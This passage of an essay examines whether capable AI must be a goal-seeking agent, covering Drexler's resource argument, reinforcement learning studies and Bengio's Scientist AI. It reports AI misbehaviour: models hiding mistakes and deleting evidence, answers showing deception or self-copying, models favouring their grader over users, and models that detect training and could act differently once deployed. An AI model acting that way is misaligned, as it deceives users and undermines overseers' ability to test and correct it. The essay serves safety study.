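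Selection also acts on whole AI products, since companies keep the ones people like and retire the others. Drexler accepts this and compares it to breeding dogs or cattle, which favours traits that are useful and pleasing to people over those that help animals survive in the wild. He expects the danger to come from systems that give people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement, as some social media feeds do. This matters for the resource claim because retraining a model on users' approval selects outputs for their effects on people, as with the recommender that learned from clicks, even if the model never develops a goal of surviving.

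Drexler also distinguishes the survival of knowledge from the survival of an individual. Suppose one self-driving car in a fleet skids on a wet tram line, and the company trains on the recording and sends new weights to every car. If the first car is scrapped the next day, the others can still handle tram lines, so the knowledge outlasts the car that gained it. But Drexler also includes patterns of behaviour in what carries over in such a fleet. If one of those patterns were the pursuit of some aim, every new copy would receive it too.

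Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek both. Drexler points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim about agents with final goals, mainly goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation without giving it a use for money or a reason to resist shutdown.

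A goal with a narrow subject can still be unlimited in this sense. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine meant to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The translator's task is limited because it ends quickly and any resources used for other purposes are wasted. The van-hiring loop also ends, after at most thirty passes. If instructed to keep a firm's transport costs low indefinitely, the same weights might produce plans in which staying switched on was useful.

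### What an existence claim can prove

According to *The Resource Frame*, the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. The creature frame needs a claim about every sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler needs only some ways of building capable AI that keep it bounded and steerable. If C(x) means that x is highly capable and D(x) means that x is a dangerous agent, the two claims are

$$\forall x\,(C(x) \rightarrow D(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x\,(C(x) \wedge \neg D(x))$$

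and a single example of the second refutes the first. Drexler's candidate is an arrangement modelled on human organisations. Some models propose plans and others assess them, people choose, separate systems carry out limited tasks, and monitors report the results. Today's models also give him better examples than he had in 2019, since a model without a `run` step can still write a proof or a plan.

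But people who worry about AI agents need not defend the first formula. Many of them expect that somebody will build at least one dangerous system:

$$\exists x\,(C(x) \wedge D(x))$$

This is compatible with Drexler's claim, and he agrees that powerful agents are possible. Building one non-agentic system proves that such systems can be built, but it doesn't show that the next system will be non-agentic too. The difference matters in practice because there are commercial incentives to build agents.

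The resource claim is also an existence claim, so Drexler's logic suits it. However, Drexler also makes claims about what happens by default, including that current training does not produce a basic drive to survive. No single example can establish that; it takes evidence about the models people actually train.

### Goals that come in with the text

Drexler acknowledges one source of trouble, which he calls the mimicry channel. Models learn mostly from text written by people, who want to stay alive, win arguments and get promoted. To predict that text well, a model has to represent how people pursue their goals, and it can reproduce this pattern when a prompt evokes it. In Drexler's view, a pattern that some contexts bring out is very different from a drive that organises everything a system does, because developers can change the contexts or the training.

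The Qwen3 results partly support him, because a short suffix changed the answers so much. The pattern also appeared in the raw models, where a discouraging suffix was less effective. A scaffold carries out the model's output whether it comes from imitation or a real drive. If the record of a task reads like a story about an employee who has made a costly mistake, and the model continues it by hiding the mistake, the `run` step will delete the evidence. Drexler's distinction is more useful afterwards, when somebody has to work out how to stop it happening again. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to address the problem earlier, by having the model treat what people wrote as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to imitate.

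Developers also put such patterns into the text deliberately. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a model with five stages of pretraining. The first used general text, and the second added questions, answers and examples of following instructions. From the third stage on, the data included material resembling records of agents at work, and the length of text the model could handle grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The weights of such a model already hold a good deal about how to behave in a loop before post-training begins. The designer objection applies openly here, since the developers chose those records to produce agents.

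### What reinforcement learning selects for

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the attempts involve tools, they score well because of their effects on files or websites, so training selects outputs for those effects.

Drexler replies that the process need not produce a model that seeks reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the weights, and the model does not collect it or add it up. Researchers who trained agents on several Atari games had to rescale the scores from game to game, which would be strange if points measured what the agents valued. Training a system to win a game also does not train it to play as often as it can. Drexler still considers such systems potentially dangerous. For example, one with internet access and the objective of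 moving money into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Drexler shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the method, but experiments are needed to find out whether it appears anyway.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval to 16 copies of one model, saved at different points in its post-training. The model was the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-3, a family of open models whose developers had released the copies. In one task, the model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if the project falls behind, on a day when a team member is ill. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of behaviour such as deception or self-copying, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

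| Copy of the model | Share of answers that counted |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, for instance in mathematics and coding. The rate rose at first, with much of the rise coming in the preference stage before reinforcement learning began, but it ended well below its starting point. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such answers and 3 started. If each of those 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In the version with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4%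 at the end.

The height of the peak is less certain than the final drop. When Alparslan and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a second judge of the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55% of tasks at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The models also had no tools, so the experiment measured only what they wrote about acting. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer might also have lowered some scores, because a model that reasoned at length before proposing anything would have had less room to write its plan.

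*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for a different tendency, that of trying to please the grader rather than do the task. Models with either aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The experimenters therefore trained models on invented documents that made their beliefs about what the grader rewards conflict with what users or developers wanted. For example, users might want brief answers while the documents described a grader that prefers long ones. The experimenters then measured how often the model followed the grader's supposed preference and how often it followed the users' or developers' wishes.

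The experimenters tested copies saved during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The copies often sided with the grader, and did so more as training went on. In another test, the experimenters compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33% in the original and 86% in the version trained to exploit flaws.

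These results are compatible with the decline in OLMo-3. When a program checks a model's sums, avoiding shutdown does little to help the model, but working out what the checker accepts can improve its score. On this evidence, Drexler seems right that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce a drive to survive. He is also right that training does not require models to seek reward, but that is less reassuring if some of them come to seek it anyway.

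The o3 experiment also comes close to the adaptation test. The experimenters changed what a model believed its output would cause, and the output changed. This is not yet acting on the world, because a grade in training counts as internal to the system. But companies put the same weights into scaffolds, where outputs change people's files and there may be no grader. A habit of choosing outputs by their expected results could then extend to results outside the system.

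### Agents and people who consult the store

Agents could still use a model that had escaped all these influences and had no goals. In a ten-step task where any mistake means failure, an unreliable agent that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. A person who gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time. If both follow a planning model that is right 99% of the time at each step, both succeed about 90% of the time. The person's success rate rises by about half, while the agent's rises more than eightfold, even though the agent itself has not changed.

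This was a bigger worry when people expected very capable planners to exist for years before agents did, because the first agents would then have had a large stock of plans to use. In practice, companies have been building agents out of the planners all along. The argument still applies to a cheap agent that can send hard questions to a stronger model.

People can supply the goals as well. An intelligence agency could ask a model with no goals to find weak points in another country's power grid, and the agency could then choose the targets and the timing. Drexler's 2019 report includes help for bad actors among the risks of AI services. A model can still be a resource if it is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the danger reduces how much safety the resource claim offers. Such a plan is easier to stop when people direct it, because they have to read the answers, talk to one another and give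 orders, which takes time and leaves traces. A scaffold with a broad instruction removes much of the need for these steps.

### Knowledge taken out of a chess player

People can also extract knowledge from a system that learned by acting, such as AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess ideas from its network, although its training included no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have.

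They started from positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to others it had considered. As the network processes a position, it produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in this space that was at least as strong at every move *t* of the preferred line as in the rejected one:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Among the directions that met all these conditions, they favoured those with few, small components, to keep each concept simple. When AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, they reversed the inequality.

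This gave far more candidates than anyone could study. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an early copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reproduce a concept better than patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Of every thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

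Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles that together covered 13 of the concepts. They made a first attempt, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. As a group, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, but another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores improved on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

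In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice a queen later and come out ahead.

The study is a proof of concept, with only four players and no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers did not explain the concepts to the players in words, and found them hard to describe themselves. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

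The study still separates knowledge from the agent that acquired it. A direction in a list of numbers cannot play chess, and a grandmaster can learn from the examples without letting AlphaZero play. But the agent had to come first, and its goal shaped what the researchers extracted. They found each concept by looking for what distinguished lines that AlphaZero rated as better for winning, so the collection covers what helps to win and leaves out anything else that might be interesting about chess.

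Drexler suggested in 2019 that, even if general intelligence first appeared in troublesome agents, developers could use those agents' skills to build more compact systems without the dangerous goals. He thought extracting a skill might be easier than learning it from experience. The early copy of AlphaZero supports him on the second point. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played positions of that kind as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. But the student was also a program that plays to win, and the extracted knowledge made it better at winning.

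## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

Researchers could extract chess concepts from AlphaZero only because someone had first built an agent that plays to win. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to train a system that has no goals at any stage. He is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the idea under the name Scientist AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building honesty into an AI would also make it safe, and that doing so requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

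### From the first proposal to a safety argument

Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). It would combine a "world model" that proposes theories to explain data with an "inference machine" that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. In their view, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

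The 2025 Scientist AI plan defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier whose designers give one class double weight has such a preference, so it counts as goal-directed. Under this report's definitions, that classifier decides by its designers' standard but does not act, so the plan aims to remove some decision criteria as well as actions.

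The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail that blocks risky outputs. The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch, because existing models have learned to imitate people and seek approval. A review of safety methods, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), calls this an "architectural" bet that growing capability can be used for explaining the world instead of acting on it.

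*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the two parts as a generator, which is free to propose hypotheses, and an estimator, which judges them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, much as a Lean kernel can check a proof from an untrusted source. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026 and revised in July, calls the estimator the Predictor and gives the generator's role to an Explainer. It adds a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

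### One claim, from press release to answer

Suppose a company announces that its new heater is safe. A language model trained on the announcement learns to write similar sentences. The Scientist AI pipeline would first rewrite the announcement as "The company stated on 3 March that its heater is safe", which is true even if the heater is dangerous. (Lu and Bengio (2026) give a similar example in *AI Safety*.) This step, called contextualization, reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven claims. Most other text becomes a record of who said what, where and when, even if the text makes no claim, like "Hello!"

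Whether the heater really is safe becomes a latent variable, something nobody has observed and the Predictor has to infer. Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If companies call their heaters safe 98% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they are not, the announcement changes the odds to

$$9 \times \frac{0.98}{0.90} = 9.8$$

which is a probability of about 0.91. The announcement is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it anyway. A laboratory test that 95% of safe heaters pass, but only 10% of unsafe ones, would raise the probability to about 0.99. A hundred websites copying the announcement would add almost nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would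 mainly learn more about the people making them.

The Predictor could still learn only what people say about heaters. To prevent this, the design requires the Explainer to include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that facts will usually be the best explanations because each one accounts for many observations. If the heater is dangerous, that fact helps explain the fire reports, the returned heaters and the angry reviews.

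The Explainer also suggests intermediate statements that could improve an answer. For the heater, it might suggest "the heater switches itself off when it overheats". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.8, and thinks the heater is safe with probability 0.99 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. The combined estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.912$$

which agrees with the direct estimate of 0.91. If the direct estimate had been 0.5, the figures would contradict one another, and training would penalise the inconsistency. The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, but the Predictor judges them all, and users can read them.

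Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, asking how likely some harm *H* is if it releases the answer and how likely if it doesn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

$$\text{log-odds}(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{log-odds}(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ \ge\ \alpha$$

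where the designers choose both *H* and the threshold α.

The answer about the heater would probably pass. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of an answer that would not. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm were 2% without the answer, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 21, an increase of about 3.0 in log-odds.

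This rule assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. If someone asks whether to unplug a smoking heater, withholding the answer could lead to a fire. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### What training may and may not use

In consequence-invariant training, nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This restriction covers the training objective, the weight-update rule and the choice among saved versions, whether the consequences have happened or are only predicted or desired.

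| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | How well the Predictor explains a fixed set of past records | Whether users liked its answers or acted on them |
| Choosing a version | Accuracy on the fixed data | Accuracy measured after deployment |
| Effects of an answer | Learning to forecast them | Being rewarded for answers with good effects |
| New observations | Adding them to the data for a later training run | Feeding them back into the current run |

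Choosing versions by their accuracy after deployment is banned because it could reward a version for making events easier to predict, as copying the best-scoring learners did in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues.

The Predictor can still learn about its own influence. Its training can include questions about how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper published a figure of 0.3, or one of 0.6. The answers can change what the Predictor expects to happen later, but no training signal must pass back through the published figure.

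A later Predictor can learn from records of what happened after an earlier one answered, as it can from any other records. But the paper forbids letting the results of deployment shape the choice of future Predictors, and this applies to the developers' management decisions as well as their training code. If a company dropped every generation of Predictor that customers disliked, it would be selecting Predictors for their effects, even if its training code complied.

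The paper also expresses the idea mathematically, as a symmetry. In one of its examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A Predictor could steer the marker towards +10 and always be accurate by forecasting 0.75 when the marker is to the left of +10 and 0.25 when it is to the right.

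Swapping left and right throughout the future gives a world that was equally likely at the start. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two worlds alike, so if *q*(*z*) is its forecast of a step to the right from position *z*, then

$$q(z) = 1 - q(-z)$$

Steering towards +10 needs a forecast of 0.75 at both −5 and +5, but the equation requires these two forecasts to add up to 1. The symmetry therefore rules out steering towards +10, but not steering towards 0, which needs forecasts of 0.75 at −5 and 0.25 at +5. The paper acknowledges this gap and notes that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

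A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every Predictor it produces. The requirement is hard to check from outside. The paper leaves open exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule in the table.

### A bound made of two numbers

Training involves chance, so the same method can produce many different Predictors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* counts one as dangerous if deploying it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The main theorem is

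$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \ \le\ C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define the two factors, the paper sorts possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior probabilities. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

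If R_shell is one in a billion, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 100 million when C_bad is 10, but at most one in ten when C_bad is 100 million. Dangerous Predictors are equally rare before training in both cases, so their rarity doesn't protect against training that favours them.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Every Predictor belongs to some band, so the overall dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and the paper argues for this without proving it.

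The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If a Predictor treated flattery as harmless, that one mistake might lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. The relevant probability would then be the chance of that mistake, which could be 1%.

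R_shell is also very hard to measure. The bands that matter most contain Predictors about as good as a trained one, and a network with random weights almost never predicts that well. According to the paper, neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band could disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

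The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If training receives no signal about consequences, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, through something else it responds to. An appendix breaks the bound for a single band into parts:

$$\text{dangerous share} \ \le\ \exp\left(K + K^{\mu} + \log N - d\,\Psi\right)$$

*K* measures how strongly the features that training responds to are linked to danger, and *K*<sup>μ</sup> allows for bias in the random starting weights. *N* is the number of patterns of error that could lead to the harm. The last term, *d*Ψ, measures how rare those patterns are, where *d* is roughly the number of possible questions. If *d*Ψ is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the limit is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If *d*Ψ is only 50, the limit is e⁵⁰, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. According to the appendix,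 *d*Ψ could fall sharply if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

### Other premises, and what the argument leaves out

So far, contextualization is a list of requirements with no algorithm that meets them. The paper also assumes that the Predictor gets close to the correct posterior probabilities and that factual statements keep their intended meaning in areas where nearly all the data are records of what people said. It supports these assumptions with informal arguments and recommends testing them.

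Another premise is that a perfect Predictor would be safe behind its guardrail. This could fail because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.01. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. According to the paper, developers have to check or assume that this does not happen in a particular deployment. The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't rely on C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, so the deployed system is safe if a perfect Predictor would be.

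"Correct" here means correct given the data. If the dataset contains nothing about a hazard, a Predictor that fails to account for it does not count as dangerous, because the correct posterior does not account for it either.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. The paper excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written queries, agents built around the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

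### Where the designers' criteria went

Lenat wrote his criteria for choosing topics into AM's code, and Scientist AI also depends on criteria that its designers choose. The first is the prior, which makes a theory half as likely for every extra bit needed to state it. If "the thermostat is faulty" takes 20 bits and "the owners misuse the heater" takes 23, the prior favours the faulty thermostat by 8 to 1. In a different language, the lengths and therefore the odds might be reversed. Plenty of evidence would outweigh this difference, but evidence from a handful of fires might not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open.

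Designers also choose the data, the harms to avoid and the threshold. Even measuring risk in log-odds is a choice. It treats an increase from one in a million to two in a million as about the same as an increase from one third to one half, unless the designers set a floor below which all probabilities count as equal.

Another choice arises when several forecasts are self-consistent, as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 were for one of the banks. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that is least definite about the future. That would presumably be 0.6, the closest to even odds, and the bank would then have a 60% chance of a run. In the June paper, the scaffold can choose the safer forecast, 0.1.

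If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. In the earlier example, the central bank stepped in only if the published figure reached 0.4. A figure just below 0.4 would be off by about 0.2, while a figure of 0.4 or more would be off by at least 0.35. The scaffold would therefore publish the lower figure, and the central bank would stay out. This seemingly neutral rule would be much worse for depositors, because the chance of a run would be 60% instead of 5%.

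*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. This is an improvement over a language model that accepts a £500 deposit by a standard nobody chose, because people can read the threshold, argue about it and change it. But an auditor who reads "withhold if the log-odds rise by at least 1" still doesn't know which answers the scaffold will withhold, because that depends on estimates from a neural network. The prior and the data are outside the scaffold, so auditing its code doesn't reveal their influence.

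The designer objection still stands as an objection about decisions, because the design moves some of the criteria into code that people can read but leaves others in the Predictor. It has a good answer as an objection about actions, provided that training works as intended. A preference for short theories is a standard for judging some theories better than others, but it does not favour any answer because of the effects that answer would have.

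That answer applies only to the Predictor. When the scaffold withholds a figure because of what the user might do with it, the scaffold is selecting an output for its effect on the world. The paper calls the guarded Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and notes that the complete system may be an agent. Scientist AI therefore supports the resource claim only if the claim is limited to the Predictor and excludes the scaffold that makes it safe to consult.

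### Can a predictor without goals become an agent?

A critic commenting on the forum LessWrong argues that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. The critic's example is a program that classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as someone calls its outputs "moves". The critic also thinks that any mismatch between the system's world model and reality could give rise to something like a persistent goal, even if the system has no hidden aims and its predictions are accurate.

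A defender answers that training signals form a spectrum. At one end, developers might train a system that takes many actions every second on a company's share price over several years. That system would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other end, the training signal depends directly on the system's outputs and not on what they cause, so an agent is much less likely, though still possible. This seems right, but it only supports the claim that such training is less likely to produce an agent, and doesn't guarantee that it won't.

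Another participant points out that the safer end may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that more computing power may itself make agency more likely. The participant gives the example of developers trying random weights for a network until they find some that score well, and suggests that nobody would consider this safer than ordinary training. This is a problem for the 2026 bound because R_shell describes networks picked in this way. If many of the random networks that predict well are dangerous, R_shell is large and the bound offers little protection even when C_bad is small.

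Training could produce a hidden optimizer, a search process inside the weights that pursues its own aims. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a random network has no coherent goals at the start of training and that a perfect scientist would have none at the end, so the danger lies in between. The June paper argues that a hidden optimizer would have to either show up in the Explainer's statements or make many coordinated errors about harm. Those errors would increase the training loss, and the bound covers Predictors that make them. This argument depends on how strong the case is for the two factors in the bound.

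The Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers do not express. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting such knowledge out "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, "the heater is safe" could come to mean roughly "a careful reader of the evidence would think the heater is safe". The two meanings give different answers only when the evidence would fool a careful reader, which is when people most need the truth. The paper argues that a wrong meaning would be hard to maintain, because the same statement has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and many people's claims all at once. It accepts that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network represents may have no expression in language. It suggests testing the Predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone said.

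The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn the Predictor into an agent by putting it in a loop like the van-hiring one, repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a program carry out the answers. The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that blocks dangerous questions and answers. For a public service, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and none about how agents behave, so nobody could ask how an expert chemist would make a drug. These defences are outside the Predictor's weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the Predictor without them. The 2025 paper says technical measures are not enough and also calls for laws and treaties.

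Some participants in the LessWrong discussion go further and argue that a predictor whose advice people follow is already an agent. The defender replies, much as in the adaptation test, that a dangerous agent's outputs depend on how people will respond, while a truthful predictor's do not, leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts. A critic asks what happens if people request code for a robot and install whatever they get. The robot might well be an agent, since a truthful answer to "What code would make this robot deliver the most parcels?" describes one, but the aim of delivering parcels came from the person who asked.

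### What developers have built so far

LawZero has not reported a working Predictor. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scale. The July press release included proposed experiments but no results. Lu and Bengio were still writing about "design requirements" in September, and in late November LawZero's research page listed no paper in which researchers built or tested a complete Predictor.

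The only experimental paper on that page tests existing language models. The researchers gave a model several sentences and disturbed its internal activity while it read one of them, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when the disturbance occurred. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use some of the same disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect them and infer that it is being trained. A Predictor with that ability could behave differently once deployed, which would make tests during training less reliable.

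Researchers have tested parts of the design on a small scale. According to the 2025 paper, they had used the proposed training methods to generate causal theories and sample them in roughly the right proportions, but only for short theories in narrow fields and with networks much smaller than those of leading models. Nobody had shown that the methods would scale up.

Scientist AI's most likely early use is monitoring other companies' agents, which Bengio proposed to a machine-learning conference in 2026 in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent is about to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and separate code compares these probabilities with limits that people have set. A fine-tuned language model could do this job sooner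 than a Predictor trained from scratch, but it would start with whatever habits it had picked up from imitating people. The June paper suggests fine-tuning such a model on contextualized data to test whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate.
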